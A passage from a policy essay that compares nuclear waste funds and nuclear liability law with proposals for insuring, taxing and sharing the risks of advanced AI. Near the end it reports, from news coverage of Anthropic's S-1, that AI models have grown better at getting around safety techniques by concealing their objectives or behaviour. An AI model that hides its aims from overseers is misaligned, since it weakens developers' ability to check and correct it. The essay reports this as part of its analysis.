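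By the same formula, one dollar grows to about $1.6 × 10⁴³ after 10,000 years. The interest rate is adjusted for inflation, so this sum is in today's prices. The world economy produces roughly $120 trillion a year, so the dollar would have grown into more than 20 years of current world output for every gram of the Earth.

No fund could earn 1 per cent a year for 10,000 years, because borrowers and companies would have to produce enough to pay the interest. If the world economy also grew by 1 per cent a year, it would end up more than 10⁴³ times its present size, on a planet with a fixed amount of matter. If it grew more slowly, the fund would own a rising share of everything, and once it owned nearly everything it could grow no faster than the economy. Either way, the 1 per cent return must stop long before the 10,000 years are up, so a projection that assumes steady growth can't show that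 compensation is cheap.

A large fund would reach the limit sooner. At 1 per cent a year, a single dollar would take about 3,300 years to grow to today's yearly world output, but Sweden's waste fund would take less than 1,000.

A small fund could in principle grow for 1,000 years, but its final value depends on the annual rate of return. One dollar becomes about $147 at 0.5 per cent and about $400 million at 2 per cent. Nobody knows which rate will be closer to the average over the next 1,000 years.

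The fund also has to survive. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that war, theft, default or a government short of cash wipes it out. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is then about 1 in 23,000. Allowing for that, the dollar's expected value is about 90 cents, but the woman in the year 3000 will almost certainly get nothing. An annual risk of 1 in 100 may not be too pessimistic. By the end of 1923, hyperinflation would have destroyed practically all the value of a German fund that held government bonds in 1914.

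### Parfit's reply: the money has to arrive

Discounting is compound interest calculated backwards. In a companion to his essay on identity, published in the same 1983 book, Parfit discusses governments that discount all the later effects of their policies. At 5 per cent a year, one death next year counts for as much as nearly 300 million deaths in 400 years. (Parfit wrote more than a billion, which is too high.) He calls such a rate indefensible because timing has no moral importance in itself.

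Parfit takes the argument about compensation seriously, though. Suppose a policy might cause deformities in children, and €200,000 would be adequate compensation for each child. To compensate a child born with a deformity next year, the government would have to set aside almost the full amount now. For a child born in 20 years, it would need only about €111,000 if the money earned 3 per cent a year. Parfit accepts that this is a reason to worry less about the later deformity, because compensation would require less money now, although the deformity itself matters just as much.

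This reason no longer applies if nobody pays. Parfit gives the example of a government that compensates none of the people with deformities because it can't tell which cases its policy caused. Doctors would likewise struggle to tell a few extra cancers from thousands of ordinary ones. If the woman in the year 3000 is never paid, it doesn't help her that €12 could have covered her compensation. Parfit worries that a discount rate hides this, because officials keep applying it after the reason for it has gone. He returned to the subject in an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

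Parfit also distinguishes benefits that people can reinvest from those they only consume. If a new airport destroys some beautiful countryside, people lose the pleasure of it every year. Nobody can invest that pleasure, so the possibility of investment returns is no reason to value next year's pleasure more than the pleasure of 2050. The same reasoning applies to harms such as a deformity.

Money also cannot make up for an early death, so even a fund that grew as planned would leave part of the harm uncompensated.

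### What survives of discounting

Discounting makes sense for bills. Suppose a company can spend €1 million on extra copper that will save €5 million in clean-up costs a century from now. If it instead invested the money at 3 per cent, the money would grow to about €19 million, enough to pay for the clean-up and leave €14 million over. Economists call this forgone investment the opportunity cost of the copper, and ignoring it would make later people poorer. Sweden is therefore right to discount the costs that its waste fund will pay.

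The example works because the harm is a clean-up bill and because someone keeps the €1 million invested and then uses it to pay the bill. If the leak also killed people, or if the company spent the €1 million on dividends, the case for skipping the copper would be much weaker.

A broader version of the argument holds that no special fund is needed, because investment makes the whole economy richer and so leaves later people better able to bear whatever they inherit. That may well be true for a few generations. But as Parfit says, the reason for giving later people's losses less weight would then be that they were richer, and some of them may not be. A farmer above a leaking repository could be poor in a rich country, and other people's wealth would help the farmer only if they shared it.

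Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis*, describes another ground for discounting: respect for citizens' preference for having things sooner. He points out that this usually leads to a different rate than opportunity cost does, so a government has to choose between them. Citizens' preferences are a poor guide here. Parfit replies that a majority's lack of concern for the future doesn't show that it is justified, and the people with most to lose from a leak in the year 3000 can't vote.

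People might also discount because they owe more to their own children than to remote descendants. Parfit allows some such favouritism, but not for grave harms. He imagines an American government that resumes atmospheric nuclear tests, expecting the fallout to kill several people. It seems wrong for the government to move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the victims will be foreigners. Andreas Mogensen argues in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that Parfit's objections to this kind of discounting are unconvincing. Even if Mogensen is right, special ties are a better reason for giving distant people less help than for exposing them to more radiation.

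A sounder reason for giving distant harms less weight is that they may never happen. Doctors may find a remedy for radiation injuries within 400 years, for example, and so prevent the deaths. But a planner should then estimate how likely the remedy is, instead of assuming that deaths become 5 per cent less important every year.

### Germany's lump sum

Discounting is easiest to justify over decades, when a real fund holds investments and has a bill to pay. Germany, which closed its last reactors in April 2023, is testing how well this works. It finances its nuclear waste from a single payment instead of a continuing fee.

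Germany's fund for nuclear waste disposal is a public foundation called KENFO. On 3 July 2017, the operators of the country's 25 nuclear power plants paid it €24.1 billion, according to KENFO. In return, the federal government took over the cost of storing and disposing of the waste. The operators must still dismantle their reactors at their own expense.

The payment included a risk premium of €6.2 billion, according to Awawda and Wimmers (2024) in *A Scenario-Based Assessment of the German Nuclear Waste Fund KENFO’s Long-Term Funding Adequacy*. The operators paid €17.9 billion for the waste itself and about a third as much again so that they would owe nothing more, even if disposal costs twice as much as expected.

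Heinz-J. Bontrup's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Neuordnung der Verantwortung der kerntechnischen Entsorgung* (2016), an economist's submission to parliament, notes that the German law largely followed the unanimous recommendations of an official commission. The law had a clear advantage for taxpayers, because the state got the money while the companies still had it, so their later bankruptcy can't affect the fund. But Sweden recalculates its fee every three years and can ask reactor owners for more, whereas Germany gave up that option. KENFO says there are no plans to add money to the fund, which should cover the costs until the end of the century.

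### Seven ways to run short

Awawda and Wimmers tested whether the fund would last. In their model, each year's balance is the previous balance plus investment returns, minus that year's costs. The fund must also hold enough liquid assets to pay each year's bills. They used a computer search to find the lowest return that keeps the fund solvent to the end, and then the lowest starting balance that does so if the fund earns its target return of 3.7 per cent a year.

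The seven scenarios differ mainly in how long Germany takes to choose a repository site. The first follows the legal deadline of 2031. The next three use later dates based on estimates from BGE, the federal disposal company. In the last three, Germany first moves the waste into central storage, which delays disposal further.

| Scenario | Disposal ends | Total cost (€ billion) | Yearly return needed | Extra money needed at end of 2024 (€ billion) |
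|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site chosen in 2031 | 2080 | 71 | 5.56% | 11.25 |
| Site chosen in 2046 | 2095 | 119 | 5.95% | 17.79 |
| Site chosen in 2057 | 2106 | 178 | 6.24% | 23.60 |
| Site chosen in 2068 | 2118 | 263 | 6.34% | 28.43 |
| Central storage, 15 years' extra delay | 2120 | 274 | 6.63% | 31.07 |
| Central storage, 20 years' extra delay | 2154 | 530 | 5.67% | 23.58 |
| Central storage, 25 years' extra delay | 2180 | 803 | 5.54% | 24.61 |

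The target return is too low in every scenario, even the one with no delays. The total costs look enormous partly because they include decades of inflation.

Most of this follows from Awawda and Wimmers's assumption that nuclear costs will rise by 1.97 per cent a year on top of general inflation, which they take to be 1.72 per cent. Together these rates almost exactly equal the target return, so the costs grow about as fast as the fund. A job that would cost €100 million today therefore requires setting aside about €100 million now, even if it won't be done for 30 years. If its price rose only with general inflation, €56 million would be enough.

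The assumption is plausible, given how fast SKB's estimates have risen in Sweden. The underlying cost figures are weaker because they come mainly from a 2015 report by an accounting firm, which relied on the power companies' own provisions. Awawda and Wimmers call the lack of reliable data their most substantial limitation. The model also assumes the same return every year, although a crash in the first decade would do far more damage than one in the last.

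Delay adds costs because Germany has to guard the waste for longer and replace storage casks every 40 years, at about €2 million each. But the last two scenarios need less extra money than the fifth. Awawda and Wimmers attribute this to the fund having more time to earn returns, but that can explain only part of the difference when costs grow almost as fast as the fund. They still conclude that sealing the repository sooner makes the whole process cheaper.

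The suggested options are to raise more money from taxpayers or through a fee, or to seek higher returns at greater risk. Making the former operators liable again would protect taxpayers, but it would be legally difficult because the state accepted payment to release them from liability. Adding a large sum to the fund could also slow the search for a disposal site by removing the pressure to finish.

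### Good returns and a later deadline

KENFO has done well since the study, returning 6.2 per cent in 2025 and 7.9 per cent in the first half of 2026 (Hansen 2026, *Atomfonds Kenfo mit Rendite von 6,2 Prozent*, Reuters). The fund paid the government €823 million in 2025 and has grown to about €28 billion.

That narrows the gap but probably doesn't close it. If the study's figures are carried forward to mid-2026 and likely payouts are subtracted, the fund would need about €33 billion to meet the original timetable and about €54 billion in the most expensive scenario, leaving it roughly €5 billion or €26 billion short, respectively. Over its whole life the fund seems to have earned about 4 per cent a year, which is above its target but well below the 5.5 per cent or more needed, according to the study.

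Bontrup is more pessimistic. According to idw's *KENFO-Fonds* (2026), a press release on his new analysis, the fund paid out €5.2 billion between 2017 and 2025 but earned only about €2.0 billion after expenses. He expects it to run out before it covers the costs up to 2099. His earnings figure appears to leave out gains on investments the fund still holds. Hansen reports that KENFO has created €8.8 billion in value since it began, which fits the current balance much better. The money may still run out, as Bontrup expects, but the payouts so far don't show that it will.

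The timetable is a bigger worry than the returns. A draft law would drop the 2031 deadline for choosing a site, which the environment ministry considers unrealistic, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Atommüll-Endlager* (2026). A report for the federal waste regulator had found that the search could last into the 2070s. BGE has now narrowed the search to less than 5 per cent of the country, and the aim is to have a site by 2050, according to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Endlagersuche wird konkreter*. Even if Germany meets that target, the fund will have to last longer than its founders planned.

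### A fund meant to last centuries

Although KENFO has professional managers and a fairly well-defined job, within ten years people were disputing whether it had enough money. Britain's Nuclear Liabilities Fund did worse. It was set up in 1996 to pay for dismantling reactors and was supposed to cover its costs from investment returns. The returns fell short, and the government had to add £10 billion in 2020 and 2021, as Awawda and Wimmers recount.

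The amount needed in a compensation fund would also depend on how fast the fund grows relative to the claims on it. Compensation for lost earnings has to rise with wages, and treatment costs may rise faster. If the woman's losses and the fund both grew by 1 per cent a year, the company would have to set aside the full €200,000 today, not €12. It could set aside less only if the fund grew faster than the claims. That might happen for decades, but it can't continue indefinitely, because the fund would eventually own the whole economy.

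Somebody must also be able to make up a shortfall. Switzerland reviews its costs and fees every five years, and its nuclear operators have to pay before taxpayers do. That works while the operators exist. By the year 3000, only the taxpayers of the time would be left to pay, and the fund was supposed to spare them.

Even a large enough balance doesn't guarantee payment, as the unspent American fund shows. KENFO may use its assets only for nuclear waste, but a later parliament could change that rule. Parliament would be more tempted to do so as the fund grew. After several centuries of good returns, the fund might be one of the largest pools of money in the country, and the people it was reserved for might never fall ill.

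A more realistic fund would pass from one government to the next instead of being set up once to last until the year 3000. Each government would estimate the claims again and top up the money if necessary. This could work as long as every government did its part, but today's companies would pay for only the first century or so. The later top-ups would come from people who had never used the electricity. Spending the woman's €12 on a better canister would probably do more for her, because the copper would work without 39 generations of honest trustees.

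## Nuclear models in proposals for AI liability

Most proposals to apply nuclear law to AI borrow the rules on reactor accidents, not the waste fund. They aim to compensate people soon after a disaster, while the company responsible or its insurer still exists. They therefore avoid the difficulty of a fund for people in the year 3000, which would have to last for centuries.

### Capped liability and compulsory insurance

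*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making developers of the most advanced AI models liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure or what the event affected, such as a power grid.

Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove negligence. It would also be exclusive, so they could sue only the developer, not a bank or hospital that used the model. The law would require the developer to buy insurance in advance and would cap its liability. These rules come from nuclear law, and they compensate for harm, not for risk. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, called for compulsory nuclear-style insurance in November 2025, according to a Financial Times article that Tran cites.

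A liability cap can act as a subsidy. Suppose an AI model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If the law caps liability at $200 billion, the developer covers only $200 million of that. Victims or taxpayers bear the other $800 million.

Trout replies that companies' liability is already capped in practice, because they can't pay more than they own. If the developer is worth $50 billion and has no insurance, unlimited liability exposes it to only $50 million of the expected loss. A cap well above what the developer could pay, combined with compulsory insurance, would make it bear more of the risk than it does now.

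That answers the claim that any cap makes things worse, but not the claim that the cap should be higher. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would probably make developers scale back without making them more careful. But scaling back a dangerous activity also reduces the risk, so Trout's case for keeping premiums affordable depends on advanced AI bringing large benefits to people other than its developers.

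It is also unclear where $200 billion of cover would come from. About $16 billion is available after a reactor accident in the United States, less than a tenth of that amount.

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) want a federal body to certify AI developers' safety practices. They think that offering capped liability as a reward could persuade companies to adopt strict standards voluntarily, but concede that a cap "does not limit the actual risk of harm".

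### Insurers as safety inspectors

Insurance might also prevent disasters. Trout expects the developers that most underestimate the risks to be the most successful, because they will hesitate least. If insurance were compulsory, they would have to pay a premium based on someone else's estimate of the risk before anything went wrong.

Besides setting premiums, American nuclear insurers subject plants to inspection. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that insures reactor owners against claims from the public, sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and recommends improvements. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the power companies, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects itself. When one company did not heed the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the company's board and the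 Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which led to the removal of the chief executive and chief operating officer.

Abraham and Schwarcz, two legal scholars whom Trout cites, doubt that insurers usually make good regulators. An insurer that pays for safety research also helps its competitors, and one that imposes strict rules may lose customers. Trout thinks these problems would largely disappear for AI catastrophes, because the risks are so large that insurers would have to pool their money instead of competing, and because developers could not refuse to buy insurance.

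The nuclear record fits this argument, but the industry also had a regulator that could intervene if self-inspection failed. Trout lists the constant threat of regulation among the reasons self-inspection worked, and does not claim that insurance can fully replace regulation. The record is therefore good evidence for using insurers alongside a regulator, but only weak evidence for relying on insurers alone.

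AI may also be harder to insure than reactors. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues estimate that more than 80 per cent of deployments depend on models from three companies, so one flaw could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. AI systems change so fast that records of past losses soon become poor guides to future losses. The report recommends basing premiums partly on tests of the systems. Trout now works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit from a larger market, and several co-authors work for insurers or AI developers.

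Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns of the effect on businesses that want to use AI. If insurers won't sell cover for AI, a law requiring it amounts to a ban unless the government or the industry provides it instead.

### Who pays when the insurance runs out?

Trout and colleagues suggest that developers set up a non-profit mutual to insure one another against catastrophes. Ordinary insurers would contribute expertise and some money, and the government would cover losses above a certain level. The report's proportions are only illustrative.

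This arrangement is modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, although the government's role under the act has changed. Tran explains that in the original 1957 version, a federal agency guaranteed compensation above the reactor owner's private insurance. Today's power reactors have no such automatic guarantee. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also uses the act as its model.

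Tran's main concern about public money is that developers could keep the profits while taxpayers paid for the losses. Governments have a stronger reason to support vaccines, for example, than commercial AI products, because vaccination protects the public and the public benefit of a commercial AI product is less clear. Covax, the international programme for distributing Covid vaccines, had a scheme that compensated people for serious side effects without requiring them to prove fault.

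Trout and colleagues answer that taxpayers are already exposed, since no government could credibly promise to do nothing after a disaster. If a government commits to help before a disaster, it can demand security measures, openness and a share of the premiums in return. This is a good reason to charge developers for the guarantee, but the charge would have to reflect the risk. Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest net income, according to the report, but this doesn't show that the price was high enough, because even an underpriced guarantee makes money until there is a major accident.

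A formal guarantee might also keep insurers from leaving the market after a catastrophe. Insurers excluded terrorism from many policies after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions of their loans, which grounded aircraft and halted construction. The United States then created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance. Trout and colleagues call that programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it encouraged risk-taking.

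In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, its competitors would be the first to cover the remainder. If the damages were $500 billion and the developer could pay $100 billion, a competitor that accounted for a quarter of the other companies' estimated risk would owe $100 billion of the remaining $400 billion.

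Price-Anderson likewise makes all reactor owners contribute after a serious accident, but Friedman's proposal is modeled on the American funds that pay the customers of failed insurers. Friedman expects shared liability to make developers monitor one another and share safety tools.

A company may take more risks if its competitors have to pay for the damage. Friedman would therefore normally make the responsible company spend everything it has first, and notes that the public already bears whatever a bankrupt company can't pay. The formula for dividing the remaining bill is less convincing, because it would use computing power, model size and revenue, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. An AI catastrophe could also reduce the value of every AI company just when they had to pay.

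AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes another way to raise money, through catastrophe bonds. Investors would put up the money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer. If a defined catastrophe occurred, some or all of the investors' money would go towards compensation. Regulators could make the bonds a condition of a developer's licence, much as nuclear operators must have cover for accidents.

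Like a waste fund, a bond of this kind sets money aside before anyone needs it. But investors would get the money back if no catastrophe happened. Trout and colleagues point out that bonds are an expensive form of cover and provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber insurance.

In July 2026 Trout and colleagues still presented the mutual, shared liability and the government backstop as options for the future. The European Union has revised its general rules on defective products but abandoned a separate AI Liability Directive in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

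### Which company is liable, and in which country?

Nuclear law can make one operator liable because a reactor has an obvious operator with substantial assets. Assigning liability for AI is more complicated. Suppose a small company in Southeast Asia adapts an American model to give medical advice, and the advice injures patients. Tran doubts that small companies could bear the liability, or that courts could always work out what each company contributed.

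Trout's proposal solves the first problem by making the American developer liable, since it has more money and knows more about the model. But the company that adapted the model might have ignored clear warnings. Germany and Austria similarly objected during the drafting of the Paris Convention that making only the operator liable could let other negligent companies avoid responsibility.

Trout and colleagues have a partial answer. Exclusive liability normally determines only whom the victims can sue. The patients could claim against the developer without waiting for the two companies to settle who was to blame, and the developer could still try to recover money from the company that misused its model.

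Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by outsiders if the operators' security was inadequate. They conclude that AI developers should also be responsible for harm that others do by deliberately misusing their systems.

Compensating victims across borders is also difficult. Until the late 1980s the Paris and Vienna conventions operated separately, so an accident in a member country of one did not automatically give victims a claim in a member country of the other. An AI treaty without the United States or China would leave a larger gap, and Tran thinks rivalry between them makes agreement difficult. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* compares possible models without recommending one.

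### A fee for risks too large to insure

Some AI disasters could cause more damage than any insurer or government could pay for. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes charging for these risks in advance. A developer would pay the government a fee each time it trained a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of its methods. The fee would rise with the adjusted computing power and the estimated risk, but Trout doesn't suggest a rate.

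The precedent is again Price-Anderson, under which the government used to charge reactor operators a fee for its guarantee, based on each plant's maximum power. Trout criticises this fee because operators could not reduce it by running their plants more safely.

To estimate the risk, the government would regularly survey experts, including the developers themselves. Experts would give their own answers and predict what others would say. If 30 per cent chose an answer that respondents had expected only 15 per cent to choose, the people who chose it would earn a bonus. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy if people expect most others to be honest.

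Developers would still have a reason to play down the risk, since a lower estimate would reduce their fees. Trout suggests paying much larger bonuses or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Most respondents would be independent experts. But the method rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so the fee would be wrong if nearly all the experts shared a mistaken belief.

Trout wants part of the money to pay for safety research, with the government adding to what developers contribute. Under the usual formula, a project that receives private contributions c₁, c₂ and so on ends up with a total of

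(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

If four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, bringing the project's total to $16 million. If only one developer contributed, giving $4 million, the government would add nothing. The formula favours research that several developers find useful. Trout accepts that both the survey method and the matching formula need more testing.

This is protection funding, and it is the only proposal here that resembles a waste fee in practice, because companies would pay in proportion to their activity and before any harm occurred.

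Trout offers the fee as an alternative to law professor Gabriel Weil's proposal to use extra court damages to charge for uninsurable risks. Suppose an AI system caused $10 million of damage in a way that showed it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. Under Weil's proposal, a court could add $1 billion, the expected cost of that disaster, to the ordinary damages.

Weil's proposal comes closer than the others to making a company pay for a risk that didn't materialise. But the person who sued would normally receive the $1 billion, while everyone else who faced the same risk would receive nothing. Trout also objects that American courts might find such damages unconstitutional, that juries would make poor estimates and that developers might spend more on lawyers than on safety.

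### Sharing an AI windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) is older than these proposals and has a different purpose. It proposed that AI developers sign a binding promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. The money would benefit humanity broadly, for example by supporting people who had lost their jobs to AI.

The longer report *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, gives an illustrative scale of payments. A company would owe nothing on annual profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output. It would give away 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of profits above 10 per cent.

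With world output at about $120 trillion, payments would begin when a company's annual profits passed $120 billion. A company with $2 trillion in profits would owe $10.8 billion on the first $1.2 trillion and $160 billion on the rest, a total of about 8.5 per cent of its profits.

O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign before anyone knows who will earn a windfall, because the promise is cheap at that stage. They considered a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. On their assumptions, the promise would cost it about $650 million in expected present value, roughly 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They argue that American company law would allow directors to make such a promise.

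One objection is that governments should tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better, but a company can sign the clause without waiting for a political majority, and the money could cross borders more easily than most tax revenue. They also accept that companies might try to evade their promise, and hope that careful drafting and monitoring would help. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a forum post, examines what a court could order if a company refused to pay. Companies may have reasons to join, since they would benefit from signing in many of the scenarios modeled in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021).

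The clause bases payments on profits rather than risk, even though part of the justification for sharing is that "humanity at large will have borne the risk". A developer that endangered everyone and made $100 billion a year would owe nothing, while a very safe one that made $2 trillion would owe $170.8 billion.

### Borrowing from waste law

*What Fälldin Knew* (Sara Eson, 2026) draws directly on Swedish waste law, though it is commentary rather than a worked-out policy. Thorbjörn Fälldin was prime minister when Sweden passed the Stipulation Act, which many people in the nuclear industry saw as an attempt to stop new reactors. Years later, a colleague at SKB, where Eson once worked, told her that they should thank Fälldin, because the law had forced the industry to find a way to manage its waste and so helped make the industry legitimate.

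Eson wants AI companies to show how they will deal with the consequences of their systems before they expand. The cost of doing so should be part of the price and rise with use, like the waste fee. Her examples are everyday harms, such as a hiring program that rejects applicants from certain postcodes, or automation that leaves a town to support people who have lost their jobs.

She acknowledges that these harms are harder to measure than nuclear waste, but replies that governments already price carbon emissions and charge companies for packaging using imperfect measures. Those charges are based on tonnes of carbon or packaging, however, and she doesn't suggest what to count for AI, how much to charge or who would hold the money. The Stipulation Act was also less demanding than her account may suggest, since a convincing plan was enough to satisfy it.

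| Proposal | Who pays, and when | How much | What the money is for | Nearest nuclear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance (Trout) | Developers, in advance | Premiums for cover up to a cap | Harm compensation | Price-Anderson insurance |
| Shared liability (Friedman) | Other developers, after a disaster | What the responsible company can't pay | Harm compensation | Contributions from all reactor owners |
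| Catastrophe bonds (AI Frontiers) | Investors, who lose their money if disaster strikes | Up to the value of the bonds | Payouts after a catastrophe | Required cover for accidents |
| Training fee (Trout) | Developers, for each large training run | Rises with computing power and risk | Safety research and other public programmes | Former fee for the government guarantee |
| Windfall Clause (O'Keefe and colleagues) | Companies that sign, after extreme profits | 1 to 50 per cent of profits within each band | Benefits for humanity | None |
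| Charge on AI use (Eson) | AI companies, as they expand | Not specified | Dealing with the consequences | Waste fee and Stipulation Act |

Accident law probably attracts more interest because most of these writers worry about sudden catastrophes. Kierans and colleagues, for example, compare a reactor meltdown with an AI system taking control. A meltdown has identifiable victims and usually a company they can sue.

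None of these proposals reserves money for people not yet born. The Windfall Clause could help them, since its money is for humanity broadly, but O'Keefe and colleagues' examples are mostly workers and poor people alive when the profits arrive. Eson recalls that SKB staff used to say they would not pass the burden on to the next generation. She treats later people as a reason to make companies pay now, but does not propose compensating those later people.

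Nuclear accident rules would serve later generations poorly even if AI law adopted them in full, partly because they limit how long people have to make claims. Tran points out that some harms from AI, such as damage to a culture or the environment, could build up slowly and have no single cause. An AI disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to make a claim. Trout's training fee is meant to cover that possibility too, but it could help later generations only by making the disaster less likely.

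## Which features of the waste funds apply to AI risk?

Trout's training fee resembles a waste fee, but a working fund must meet six conditions. It needs someone to charge and a unit to charge by, a cost that experts can estimate, a protective measure to buy, people who will be alive to benefit, money that neither the payer nor the treasury can take, and an institution that lasts. Nuclear waste meets most of these conditions reasonably well, and AI meets fewer.

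A useful source of evidence about AI is the S-1 that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published in October 2026. An S-1 is the prospectus that American companies file before first selling shares to the public, and Anthropic's has more than 90 pages on risks. Companies list risks at length partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning in a prospectus doesn't show that the harm is likely. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays the danger down to look like a normal business.

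### A company to charge and a unit to charge by

A reactor has a licensed owner and a meter that counts kilowatt-hours. The largest AI developers have something close to this. Usage-based sales brought in 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026), so the company already measures much of what its customers use.

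Use is a poor measure of AI's danger, though. Every kilowatt-hour from a reactor leaves roughly the same amount of spent fuel, but the danger from AI varies greatly between uses. A million answers about lost parcels may leave no lasting hazard, while a single conversation that helped someone make a pathogen could lead to millions of deaths. A charge on sales would also miss the danger from a company's internal use of its own models. Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that misaligned behaviour in this work, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend, could introduce vulnerabilities into future models.

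The charge would also miss much of the use of open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers. In a Capgemini study, 59 per cent of executives at large companies planned to use more of these models over the next year, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. A charge of 1 per cent probably wouldn't make many customers switch, but a charge of 20 per cent might.

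A fee can raise money without measuring danger exactly. The American waste fee charged well-run and badly run reactors at the same rate. But a fee like that doesn't make anyone more careful, because an AI developer could halve the risk from its models and still pay the same amount. The large AI developers, at least, can be identified and charged, but there is only a crude measure to base a fee on. The computing power used in training probably tracks risk better than sales do, although a fee based on it would miss a small model trained on dangerous biology.

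### A cost that experts can estimate

Estimates of the cost of nuclear waste disposal have often been too low. *Risk and Responsibility Sharing in Nuclear Spent Fuel Management* (De Roo, 2010) shows that the expected cost per kilogram in the United States nearly doubled between 1989 and 2007. These errors are still small compared with the disagreement about AI risk.

Suppose an AI disaster would cost $10 trillion, and one expert puts the chance at 1 in 100 each year while another puts it at 1 in 100,000. The expected cost is then either $100 billion or $100 million a year, and nobody can tell from past disasters which expert is closer. Tran calls this Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Unlike the odds on a roulette wheel, the odds of an AI catastrophe are unknown, and nobody has a complete list of the forms it could take.

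Insurers have the same difficulty. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophic incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. More capital would help with capacity, but it wouldn't help insurers work out what premium to charge.

Some people hope that catastrophe bonds would reveal a price for the risk, because investors would bet their own money on it. Trout and colleagues think this would work only to a limited extent. The bonds are complicated, developers know far more about their models than investors do, and someone would still have to do an expensive risk assessment before selling a bond.

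A better defence of an AI fund is that, like a waste fund, it could budget for protection without estimating the cost of harm. Riksgälden, Sweden's debt office, estimates what tunnels, copper and wages will cost, not the cost of cancers in the year 3000. A government could likewise budget for ten years of testing AI models and guarding the computers that hold them without agreeing on the chance of disaster. AI therefore meets the condition that costs can be estimated if the fund pays for a defined programme of protection, but not if it has to cover the harm. It would be harder to know whether the programme would work than to estimate its cost.

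### A protective measure worth buying

Under KBS-3, Sweden has a specific job to pay for, which is filling and burying about 6,000 canisters. Nobody has an equivalent plan for AI. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that its safeguards are adequate or that it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). It also says its models may develop too quickly for it to evaluate or safeguard them properly (Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*).

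Anthropic disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. As a result, its ability to measure how well they are aligned with its intentions "may decline", Nolan reports. SKB doesn't have this problem when it tests copper, which corrodes the same way whether or not inspectors are watching. This is one reason engineers can learn about copper from experiments.

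But Sweden had no finished design in 1977 either. The power companies developed KBS-3 because the law required a plan, and no experiment has confirmed that a canister will last 100,000 years. Some partial measures against AI risk are already available. Developers can guard their models against theft and pay outsiders to test them, and governments can stockpile protective equipment in case someone uses AI to design a disease. These precautions would be useful even if nobody found a reliable way to align advanced models.

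AI risk is a good case for spending money on research and precautions, but a weaker case for a fund that saves up for one large job, because such a fund requires people to know what the job is. That condition is partly met for theft and misuse, but not for the possibility that people lose control of an advanced system. Swedish engineers also worked on a hazard that declines by itself, whereas developers keep making AI more capable.

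### Who would be left to benefit?

If Sweden's repository leaks in the year 3000, most people in the country will be unharmed and able to help the rest. AI could affect later generations by doing lasting harm to survivors, leaving people under a continuing risk, or causing human extinction.

Suppose attackers use an AI model to design a virus that kills 50 million people and keeps circulating for decades. The harm would be lasting, but there would be survivors. Before the attack, a fund could have paid for checks on who buys synthetic DNA. Afterwards, it could pay for treatment and compensate people for lost earnings. If the virus disabled 10 million people, a balance of $100 billion would provide $10,000 for each of them.

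A continuing risk might come from a flaw that passes unnoticed from one generation of AI models to the next while hospitals and power grids come to depend on the models. Anthropic says that such inherited flaws could be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News. People in 2100 would live with the chance of a sudden failure, much as people above a repository live with the chance of a leak. A fund could pay engineers to look for the flaw. It could also offer risk compensation, but $100 billion divided among 10 billion people is $10 each, and most of them would probably prefer that someone fixed the flaw. If the systems failed, the fund could compensate any survivors for their losses.

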